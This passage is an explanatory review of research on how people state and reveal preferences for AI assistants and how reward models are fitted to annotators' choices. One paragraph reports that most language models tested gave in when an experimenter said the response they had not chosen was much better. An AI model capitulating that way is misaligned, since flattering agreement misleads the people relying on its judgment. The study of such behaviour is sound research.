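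When a question doesn't specify a range, people probably supply their own, as Fischer suggests, according to Monat. A PRISM participant who rated factuality 90 out of 100 may have imagined an assistant that makes things up. That person could be right about what matters to them and still ignore small differences in accuracy between two mostly accurate responses.

### Questions that put the range in front of people

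In swing weighting, people value the change from each attribute's worst level to its best. A person imagines a chatbot with the worst level of every attribute and picks the one they would raise to its best level if they could raise only one. That improvement gets 100 points, and the person scores the others relative to it. Someone whose answers matched the Hebei choices would give 100 points to cutting the price from 20 yuan to nothing, 57 to making the information practical, 49 to raising accuracy from 60% to 100%, and 48 to making the information very easy to understand.

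Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared swing weights with direct importance ratings and with trade-off questions, which ask how much of one attribute a person would give up to gain some of another. According to Monat, the range sensitivity index was 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. Swing weights are therefore a large improvement over direct ratings, although the Cavalier still narrowly wins at 0.62. The trade-off questions had their own bias, giving more weight to the most important attribute than the other two methods did.

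Best-worst scaling addresses a different problem, which is that some respondents call everything important. Each question shows a handful of attributes, and the person picks the most and the least important. With four attributes, these two picks settle five of the six possible pairwise comparisons. The simplest score for an attribute is the number of times people picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important. Because a person can't put everything first, the answers separate attributes that would all get 90 on a slider. But if the question only names the attributes, people still have to guess the range each one covers. Showing specific levels instead, such as "wrong 40% of the time" or "costs 20 yuan", would help with this.

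Another approach is to ask people about the features of a concrete example. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used imaginary mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. People said which of two mushrooms they preferred overall, which they preferred on each feature, and which features had mattered to their overall choice. The reward model learned from all three kinds of answer.

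Peng and colleagues created extra training data by assuming that any feature a person didn't mention was irrelevant to their choice. If someone picks a lightweight green mushroom over a heavy red one and mentions only colour, the method adds a comparison in which a heavy green mushroom is preferred to a lightweight red one.

In simulations, this method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, especially when only one or three of the six features mattered. It also did better when real people wrote the descriptions of their preferences among flights. The results were similar in a final experiment, in which 36 people answered questions about mushrooms, with 12 people assigned to each of three question formats. People who described the important features did not report significantly more frustration than those who only compared mushrooms, but a study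 with 12 people per group could easily fail to detect a difference.

However, the participants had no preferences of their own about the mushrooms. Peng and colleagues gave them the reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score. The study therefore shows that people can communicate weights they already know, but it did not test whether people know the weights behind their own preferences.

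This matters for the extra training data. Suppose a user picks the longer of two responses, is unaware that its length influenced them, and explains that it was more informative. The method would add a comparison in which the chosen response is the shorter one and the user still prefers it. That comparison may misdescribe how the user chooses, though it might be closer to what they would want on reflection. It would also be difficult to create, because nobody can swap the lengths of two texts without changing much else, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping features may be hard in text.

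### What privacy is worth, and what people do about it

Privacy is the classic example of a gap between what people say and what they do, and range dependence can explain part of that gap. In *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) asked 833 European job seekers about sharing personal data to check hiring software for bias. When participants ranked seven attributes directly, they put the type of data and how it was protected near the top. When they chose between described schemes, the purpose of the check and the payment mattered more.

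But the choices offered only two kinds of protection. Both anonymised and encrypted the data, and one also split it between organisations so that none could read it alone. Someone can care a great deal about data protection but not much about this difference. The differences in payment, which ranged from nothing to $5, are easier to picture. What people said about themselves also had some connection to their choices, as participants who reported taking active steps to protect their privacy gave less weight to the purpose and the payment.

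Zou (2026), who works for a company called Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Each person chose six times between two subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price and in three aspects of how they handled conversations and answers.

| Feature of the plan | Value per month | Increase in the chance of choosing the plan |
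|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 11.6 percentage points |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 6.7 percentage points |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 3.1 percentage points |

People's choices reflected their stated concerns. The most concerned users valued avoiding human review at more than $15 and avoiding training at nearly $7. The value of avoiding human review rose with the sensitivity of the task, from $9.45 to $15.24, while the value of avoiding sponsored answers stayed flat. The Hebei women, by contrast, would have paid only about 0.8 yuan (12 cents) to stop a chatbot from collecting their questions and answers, which was indistinguishable from zero. "Privacy" in a survey could refer to any of these practices, and people seem to place very different values on avoiding each one.

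People's behavior looks less consistent. More than 80% of Zou's participants were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection, and about 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations. Zou argues that people don't act because they lack knowledge rather than concern. In a regression, knowing the training policy was associated with using 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with using 0.17 more.

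The two effects in this comparison are also measured over different ranges. People either know the policy or don't, so the full effect of knowing it is 0.34 tools. Concern runs from 1 to 5, so its full effect is 4 × 0.17, or about 0.7 tools. Most people were at 4 or 5, so concern can't explain many of the differences between them, but that doesn't make it unimportant. Knowledge might also result from taking precautions, since people may discover the training policy while looking for the setting that turns training off.

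The list of tools also leaves out the simplest precaution, telling the assistant nothing private. Concern about data use was the main reason people declined to use AI for personal advice.

Users' choice of assistant gives a rougher comparison. Among people who ranked both for trust, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for 7%. Only about a third of users had tried Claude in the past month, and those who stayed with it presumably liked it, so the trust rankings and usage shares partly describe different people. Users also choose assistants for reasons other than trust. For example, Claude's 33% share of coding tasks probably has more to do with the quality of its code than with its privacy policy.

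### Imaginary money and visible accuracy

The $11.20 value for avoiding human review may be too high. A dollar value is the weight on a feature divided by the weight on price, so it can be large because people care about the feature or because they don't care much about the price. An extra dollar a month made Zou's participants only one percentage point less likely to choose a plan, and people may well respond more strongly when the money is real. If their real sensitivity to price were twice as high, avoiding human review would be worth $5.60. Only 32% of ChatGPT's users and 18% of Gemini's were on a paid plan of any kind. Zou therefore describes the figures as relative valuations, not market prices.

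Zou's calculation also excludes answers in which people chose neither plan. Someone who would never pay for an assistant can still prefer one hypothetical subscription to another.

Few studies in this field check stated choices against real behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that all 27 studies in their review used hypothetical choices, and that none compared the results with what people later did. They cite earlier work in which choice experiments correctly predicted more than 93% of choices. That figure is encouraging, but it needs to be compared with a baseline. If 90% of patients accept a vaccine, for example, predicting that everyone will accept it is right 90% of the time.

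A choice experiment also can't measure the weight of an attribute that its designer left out. The Hebei researchers chose their six attributes carefully, using a literature review, three rounds of consultation with ten experts and a trial survey of 100 women, but nobody in the main survey could show a preference for a chatbot that admits when it is unsure. Zhang and colleagues found that designers often included attributes that turned out to matter little, such as presentation format, which ranked last in 9 of 30 applications. Effectiveness ranked first in 17. Some of that difference may again come from the ranges designers chose. One study, for example, varied diagnosis time from 0 to 30 minutes and accuracy from 60% to 100%.

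Designers also decide which options people can compare. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a plan to test how this affects people's choices, using about 5,000 American adults. Half would choose only among assistants from private companies, and the other half would also see one from a public institution. The plan also varies whether participants choose before or after answering questions about trust and privacy, which could show whether those questions influence their choices.

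Choice experiments differ from real use mainly because participants see each chatbot's accuracy listed next to its price. In real use, no answer is labelled "60% accurate", and the PRISM results suggest that people judge factuality partly by cues such as length. The women in Hebei could prefer a chatbot they were told was more accurate, yet still pick the wrong answer when comparing two responses about their own symptoms. Their choices are useful evidence that accuracy should count, but a developer who acts on them needs a way to measure accuracy that doesn't depend on users noticing it.

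## Choices that people do not recognise or repeat

The studies so far mostly used people's choices to check what they said they wanted. This works only if people would make the same choices again. Someone who picks the longer response today and the shorter one tomorrow has not shown much about which length they prefer, and a survey answer that conflicts with one of those picks isn't necessarily wrong. Researchers have tested whether people recognise a choice they have just made and whether they judge the same thing the same way twice.

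### Annotators who defended the response they had rejected

Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly showed them the other face as if they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, an effect called choice blindness, and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) reports an experiment that used the same trick on annotators. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons. After half of their choices, they had to explain the decision on a new page that showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". Four times per person, this was the response they had rejected.

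The participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One person had chosen a response explaining that people link Lucifer with the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the person praised it for "specific and accurate information".

But few of the justifications were this bad. Wu used language models to sort them into four types and checked the results by hand.

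| Type | Justifications | What the person wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 18 (9%) | Said that this was not the response they had chosen |
| Recall | 69 (34.5%) | Described the response they had really chosen |
| Accepted | 42 (21%) | Described the response they had rejected |
| Generic | 71 (35.5%) | Something that fits either, such as "Good response. I like it" |

Only the 42 "accepted" cases clearly show people defending the wrong response. In the 69 "recall" cases, people gave reasons that fitted their real choice while the other response was on the screen. Wu takes this as a sign of implicit memory. A more ordinary explanation is that they had just read both responses, believed the heading and saw no need to read the text again. Either way, they remembered something about why they had made their choice.

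The count of detections was also strict, because a person who wrote that the displayed response was poor but didn't say it was the wrong one counted as not having noticed. Nine people who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire at the end. If they are included, 40% of participants showed some awareness of it.

Failing to notice a swap is weak evidence about whether the original choice was a good one. Someone who remembers picking the more detailed answer about Columbus, but not its wording, could miss the swap and still pick the same answer next week. To find out whether people repeat their choices, a researcher would have to show them the same pair again later, which Wu leaves to future work. Wu argues that annotators who notice a swap but keep quiet still produce a corrupted training signal. This would only happen if something in the pipeline swapped the responses, and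 an ordinary annotation platform stores the original click.

Earlier experiments that Wu cites give a better reason for concern, because the false feedback changed what people wanted. People became more likely to choose faces they had been told they preferred, and secretly reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted their voting intentions. An assistant that tells a user "you prefer short answers" might have a similar effect, though these experiments did not test that.

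Wu's participants agreed with the original annotators on only 56.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the choices were probably close calls or made carelessly. But the participants and annotators were different people, so the disagreement reflects real differences in taste as well as unstable choices.

Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't clearly help. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the response they had just rejected. Nine of them almost always objected, but this was easy because their earlier answer was still in the conversation. When the experimenter correctly described a model's choice but then said the other response was much better, the models usually gave in. The median rate was 91.4% across the thirteen models for which this test was run correctly.

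### Flipping labels on purpose

In a separate experiment, Wu tested how much unreliable choices would harm a reward model. Instead of the 50 participants' choices, Wu used about 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of them, and trained two reward models on the result. One had 86 million parameters and the other 2 billion, both small by current standards.

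Wu measured the reward margin, which is how much higher the preferred response scored than the rejected one, on average, in comparisons held back from training. Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and flipping 32.6% halved the larger model's. Yet the share of pairs that the smaller model ranked correctly barely changed until the labels were close to random.

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
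|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The Bradley-Terry formula makes this combination likely. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer response A to response B, which the formula turns into a lead of 2.2 points. If someone flips 20% of the labels at random, A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A is still ahead, but its lead falls by about half, to 1.05. A reward model fitted to noisier choices should be less confident, and if the loss of confidence is uniform, a developer could correct it by multiplying all the scores by two.

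With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model's predictions changed on about 11% of the test pairs. Its accuracy fell by much less because many of the changes corrected wrong answers. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation between training runs.

Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a model trained on the unflipped labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and disappeared at 50%, as it had to, because flipping half of the labels leaves nothing to learn. The flawed models' own scores for their picks kept rising with the number of responses, but the highest of 64 scores will usually be higher than the highest of two, even if the scores are unrelated to quality. A developer therefore can't use a reward model's rising scores as evidence that it is working.

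Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This matters because annotators are presumably least reliable on close calls. But Wu reversed every close call, whereas an undecided annotator picks the "wrong" response only about half of the time, so the test was much harsher than ordinary indecision.

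Wu's 91% is the share of swaps that people failed to report after they had chosen. It cannot be converted into a share of labels to flip, and none of the other percentages estimates how many real labels are wrong either. The experiment shows the consequences of various error rates, but someone still has to measure the actual rate.

### Judgments with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' judgments on a range from genuine preferences to non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion. The constructed preferences that Slovic described fall in between and carry some information. They treat a fourth kind of judgment separately, where the person misread the AI's response or misunderstood the task. The idea of non-attitudes dates from 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave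 nearly unrelated answers. People without an opinion may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

The paper recommends that developers train on genuine preferences, drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, and fix the question if it caused the problem. It proposes four checks for telling these cases apart.

| Check | What the annotator judges | What a mismatch suggests |
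|---|---|---|
| Time | The same item on a later occasion | No real preference |
| Wording | The same content in different words | A preference built from the wording |
| Order | The same responses in the opposite order | Low effort, or a habit of picking by position |
| Related items | Different items that involve the same value | No settled position on that value |

Consistency checks can't detect that a person always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "kind", because that person's answers would still be consistent.

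Few preference datasets include repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to look for accidental repeats. They searched PRISM for nearly identical prompts rated by the same person and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 136 inconsistent pairs among 683, or 20%. Only 65 of the 136 involved the same response. The other 71 don't show inconsistency, because people were rating different responses, as PRISM asked them to.

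A check on a much larger set of PRISM pairs has the same problem. A measure of unstable preferences should fall as the prompts become more alike, but about 54% to 55% of the pairs were inconsistent whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. Participants rated up to four models' responses to each opening prompt, so most of the inconsistent pairs are probably a good and a bad answer to the same question. This makes it hard to accept Ghafouri and colleagues' claim that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar pairs.

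The strictest test compared only ratings that the same person gave to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. This left 44 cases, in which the ratings differed by an average of 35 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors in doing the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view.

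The researchers based these labels partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so the labelling of all the greetings as non-attitudes reflects that criterion rather than a discovery. They also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, and acknowledge that the sample therefore doesn't show how common the problem is.

Some of the gaps also have innocent explanations. A participant could reasonably give a stock greeting 100 next to three broken responses and 50 next to three friendlier ones. Several prompts, such as "Do you want to change the topic?", only make sense in the middle of a conversation, where PRISM showed two responses from the same model. Some repeats may therefore have been identical texts on one screen, with the participant trying to say which was better.

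### The same request in different words

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent and thought one prompt was clearly worse in each of the other four.

In the equivalent pairs, people's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, people rated the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points worse only 8% of the time.

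Most people were fairly consistent, and some of the exceptions are debatable. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The first reactor prompt had an average rating of 80 and the second 65, and people who know little about reactors might well think that maximising power sounds like part of an engineer's job. In a pair about public information on Goldman Sachs executives, where the wording hardly affects how dangerous the request sounds, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

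In their broader figure for PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues count 36% of the paired ratings as inconsistent, meaning at least 15 points apart. But this includes the four pairs in which they expected a difference. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies were cases where people rated the worse prompt as worse.

### Who gets filtered out

Their most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by 13 points. One might expect this filter to use the repeated or reworded prompts. Instead, it uses how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm or privacy:

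inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the person's ratings

The ratio compares how much ratings vary within the theme with how much they vary in random sets of the same size. A ratio well below 1 counts as a sign of a stable preference, and a ratio near 1 means the ratings within the theme vary as much as a random selection.

However, prompts within a theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. Suppose five prompts about animals range from why cats hiss to how to torture one. A careful annotator rates them 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95, which gives a variance of 1,060. If random sets of that person's ratings have an average variance of 1,000, the ratio is 1.06, so the annotator looks no better than random. A second annotator rates all five prompts 90 and gets a perfect ratio of 0. If both would give the same ratings next month, they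 are equally stable, and the first has paid more attention to the prompts.

The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings that were on average 13.19 points higher than those of the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. But the difference could also arise because people who consider nearly everything in a theme very harmful give ratings that vary little, while people who distinguish between mild and serious cases give more varied ratings with a lower average. Filtering out inconsistent annotators may therefore remove people with a more lenient or more nuanced view, however firmly they hold it.

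The 13.19 points is the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes it as the effect of filtering. If the halves contributed the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% comes from a simulation in which five randomly drawn annotators vote on each prompt, with ratings above 50 counting as votes for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority vote on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues don't show how these counts produce 18.6%. Since both halves changed some results, it would help to know how many a random half would change.

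Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't exclude a particular demographic group. But it favours strict raters over lenient ones, so an assistant trained on the remaining ratings would presumably refuse more often. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

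Their practical advice is better than the filter. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 other items between each item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. The repeats would directly test whether people make the same choice again, which the variance within a theme doesn't.

Even so, 20 repeats are too few to distinguish random choices from a weak preference. Someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time, independently each time, will contradict themselves in an average of 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of repeats, compared with 50% for someone who picks at random. Over 20 repeats, the averages are 7.5 and 10 contradictions, and chance often shifts the count by two or more. Dropping individuals on this evidence would therefore remove many people with a real but weak preference. Using the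 repeats to estimate the noise in the whole dataset would be much safer.

### Changing how people judge

If circumstances affect people's choices, a developer could try to control them when collecting preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether annotators' beliefs about an AI system affect their choices. One group of participants first saw a self-driving car drive well, another saw it crash, and a third saw neither. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of videos of the car, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one.

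People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Ignoring ties, a random person from the crash group would favour caution more than a random person from the other group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no such video. The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants, and only answers they gave with extremely high confidence.

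These choices changed with the context, which was sensible because a fast route along a cliff is worth teaching to a skilled driver but not to a learner. Dandekar and colleagues therefore recommend telling annotators what the system can and can't do. Someone judging an assistant's answers might similarly prefer more caveats after learning that it often invents facts.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the formula that the reward model assumes. Participants learned a simple game in which a van loses points for each move, gains them for collecting coins and gets 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared short stretches of driving. One formula assumes that people prefer the stretch that earns more points, and the other that they prefer the one with better decisions. The formulas predict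 different choices when, for example, a van picks up a coin by driving away from its destination.

Each of the three studies tried a different way of influencing people and compared those people with a control group that simply gave its preferences. In the first, participants saw the relevant numbers for each stretch, already calculated. In the second, they learned to calculate the numbers themselves and practised with feedback. In the third, only the question changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making".

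| Method | Target | People (influenced / control) | Did choices move toward the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Points so far | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Showing the numbers | Better decisions | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Points so far | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Better decisions | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Rewording the question | Points so far | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) |
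| Rewording the question | Better decisions | 9 / 9 | Not significantly |

The p-values indicate whether a shift is likely to be due to chance, not how large it is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the effect of rewording as relatively small. They also ran the tests on individual choices. Each group of nine or ten people made several hundred choices, so the p-values may understate the uncertainty from having so few people. In the rewording study, they excluded 33 of 60 participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention.

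The effects didn't always carry over. When participants trained on the van game judged a different game about a spaceship, training on points so far still had its intended effect, but training on better decisions made no difference to their choices. In a version of the van game with an element of luck, neither reworded question significantly moved people toward its intended formula, and one moved them toward a different formula.

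Choices that fit the formula better usually led to a better reward model, as measured by how well a van trained on it played. The exception was the group trained to count the points scored so far, whose choices fit the formula more closely than the control group's but led to vans that played worse.

One objection is that this training shapes preferences instead of measuring them. After training, participants answered "Which path has the highest score so far?", a question about arithmetic, instead of "Which path do you prefer?" When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), those trained on points so far averaged 4.2, compared with 6.3 for those trained on better decisions, which suggests that the first group learned to apply a rule they only partly believed in.

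Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't try to change what people value, only how they express it. That defence is fair in a game, where the researchers set the points themselves and can check whether the reward model recovers them. Nobody has such a list of points for what users want from an assistant. If a developer trains annotators to reward accuracy and ignore length, their choices will reflect those instructions. This may well improve the assistant, but the choices are no longer evidence of how much users care about length.

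## Limited attention and what it does to a fitted reward

People can choose consistently and still overlook something important. An annotator who never checks dates may prefer a fluent answer with a wrong date each time they are asked, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) examines what happens when a developer fits a reward to choices like these.

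The Bradley-Terry formula sets the log odds of a choice equal to the difference between two scores. (For a probability p, the log odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p).) Xing's model adds two terms:

log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

Attention is zero or more, and at zero, people's choices don't depend on the values. The default covers anything that tilts the choice regardless of value, such as the order of the responses or an eye-catching format. Xing includes salience in the default. Value means the judgment the developer wants people to reach after considering everything relevant, which may differ from what those people care about.

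The model draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people stop gathering information when learning more isn't worth the effort. Xing presents the equation as a simplification inspired by that theory, not as a result derived from it.

### Equal value or an unnoticed difference

Suppose people choose A over B 55% of the time, which is a log odds of 0.2. All of these (invented) explanations fit:

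| Explanation | Default | Attention | A's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are nearly equal | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A is much better, but few people notice | 0 | 0.05 | 4 |
| A is much better, but B looks more appealing | −3.8 | 1 | 4 |
| B is better, but A looks more appealing | 1.2 | 1 | −1 |

A developer who uses the Bradley-Terry formula would conclude that the responses are nearly equal. That could be a serious mistake if B contains a subtle false claim about a drug and most annotators missed it.

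More votes would measure the 55% more precisely but wouldn't show its cause, because every row predicts exactly 55%. A developer could pick any values for A and B and any level of attention, and some default would still bring the prediction to 55%. A larger reward model fitted to the same choices has the same problem.

If there are no defaults, the majority's choice shows which response is better, but not by how much. When attention is low, the developer needs many more votes to learn which is better. Suppose A's true lead is either 1 or −1 and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of getting the sign wrong. Xing's lower bound on the number of votes needed is 4 if attention is 1, and 325 if attention is 0.1.

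Economists who study rational inattention have a similar problem. In *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026), recovering people's values from their choices requires extra information, such as already knowing part of what they value. The paper has no result for recovering values when people's prior beliefs are completely unknown, though moderately wrong beliefs are manageable.

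People who call accuracy very important in a survey may give it little weight in their choices only because they fail to spot false claims. But the model can reconcile any survey with any set of choices, so this explanation is useful only if researchers measure attention separately. A developer could instead infer attention from the survey answers, but that would assume the answers are right, which is what is in doubt.

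### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Limited attention does little harm if attention is the same for every pair, because the fit then multiplies every score by the same number. It does more harm when some differences are easier to notice than others. In Xing's main example, three responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and e is a small positive number.

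| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Actual choices if e = 0.4 | Fitted prediction if e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | e | e | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | e/2 | e | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 5e | 5e | 88% | 75% |

For instance, A, B and C could be answers to a history question, with C giving the wrong year. B gives the right year in its first line, so the error is easy to spot when people compare B with C. A has the best explanation but mentions the year only near the end, so people who compare A with C often miss the error.

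In every pair, most people choose the better response, but no single set of scores can reproduce the log odds of their choices, so the fitted scores can only approximate them. If each response had a single score, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C would equal A's lead over C. Here the first two leads add up to e + 5e = 6e, but A's lead over C is only e.

Set C's score to 0, and call the other two scores x for A and y for B. The fitted leads are x − y, x and y, and they should be as close as possible to e, e and 5e. When e is small and each pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry fit is nearly the same as minimising

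(x − y − e)² + (x − e)² + (y − 5e)²

The minimum satisfies two equations:

2x − y = 2e

2y − x = 4e

The solution is x = 8e/3 and y = 10e/3, so B ranks first even though A is better and most people prefer A to B. B scores high because it beats C easily, and it does so because C's error is easy to see next to B. The approximation is for small e, but Xing reports that the exact fit gives the same order when e is 0.4.

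The result depends on which pairs people compare. If A against B had more than twice as many votes as any other pair, the approximate fit would put A first. Counting majorities would also give the right order here, but it could fail if there were defaults.

The example also requires three responses to the same prompt. HelpSteer2 has only two per prompt, so no such conflict can arise within a prompt, and a reward model could in principle fit every pair. Conflicts could still arise when the model applies what it learned from one prompt to another, but Xing leaves that case to future work. The example proves that a reversal can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

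### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

In the example, the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to e + 5e − e = 5e. If A, B and C each had a single score, the sum would be zero. Xing looked for loops like this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer.

The dataset covers 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing dropped ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The part of the log odds that no single score per model can represent made up 4.2% of the total. Random noise produces some of this even when one score per model is correct, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting scores. The simulations averaged 2.5%, and a share as high as 4.2% was rare (p = 0.008).

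The votes therefore probably don't fit a single score per model, but they come very close. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after adjusting for noise. For comparison, a fair coin flip carries 1 bit. The evidence against a perfect fit is also somewhat fragile. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, the p-value rose to 0.06, and adding pairs with few votes made the result clearly non-significant.

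Xing acknowledges that limited attention is only one possible cause, because the votes pool many voters and prompts. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, even if everyone reads every word. Different prompts can also produce a cycle like this if one model is better at code and another at poetry.

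The test can also miss a real problem. If voters always gave one model an extra half point for attractive formatting, single scores would fit perfectly and simply include the bonus. (Adjusting the votes for style is an attempt to remove bonuses of this kind.)

### What response times add

If choices can't separate value from attention, other measurements, such as response time, might. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people compared two tilted bars in 31,854 trials and picked the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was in each trial. People took 2.2 seconds on average to choose when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

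A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is 350 times as much but still very little, since identifying one of the four possible sizes takes up to 2 bits. The figure for choices is near zero by design, because either bar was equally likely to be closer and so the pick alone gives no information about the size.

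People differed in how well they told the bars apart. The same difference between two bars shifted the log odds six times as much for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive. People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. An extra second of looking was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing that bar, nearly as much as one step of real difference between the bars. However, people may look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

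Xing recommends that annotation platforms record response times to help separate near-ties from large differences that people failed to notice. The experiment doesn't show that this would work, because the large differences that people judged quickly were mostly ones they could see. Someone who overlooks a false claim might take as long as they would over a tie, or decide quickly because the answer reads well.

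Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a more detailed model of decisions, in which a person gathers evidence until it clearly favours one option. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, and the scale is set suitably, the model implies that

difference in value = average choice / average response time

Response times are most useful for lopsided choices. If 90% of people choose A, the average choice is 0.80, and if 99% do, it is only slightly higher, at 0.98. But in the model, the difference in value has doubled from 1.1 to 2.3, and the average response time has fallen by about 40%. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also found that response times add information when preferences are strong. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that they can help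 a reward model adapt to types of people it hasn't seen before.

When choices split evenly, the average choice is 0, so the formula gives a difference of 0 no matter how long people took. It can't find the hidden differences that worry Xing. Response times could expose people who click without thinking, but careful readers who miss an error would have response times much like those of careful readers who see two equally good answers.

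The formula also needs the time people spent deciding, excluding the time they spent reading. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on preferences between images, where reading time isn't an issue. Reading time is a serious issue for text, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) found in *ResponseRank* when they trained reward models on about 10,000 pairs of AI responses.

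Their method assumes only that a quicker choice signals a stronger preference when the same annotator judges texts of similar length. It trains the reward model to give larger score differences to pairs with stronger preferences. They also tried other signs of preference strength and tested the results on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark used for HelpSteer2.

| Sign of a strong preference | Score on RewardBench 2 |
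|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley-Terry fit) | 52.6% |
| Short response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| The annotator called the preference "clear" and not "slight" | 53.2% |
| Four annotators agreed | 55.6% |

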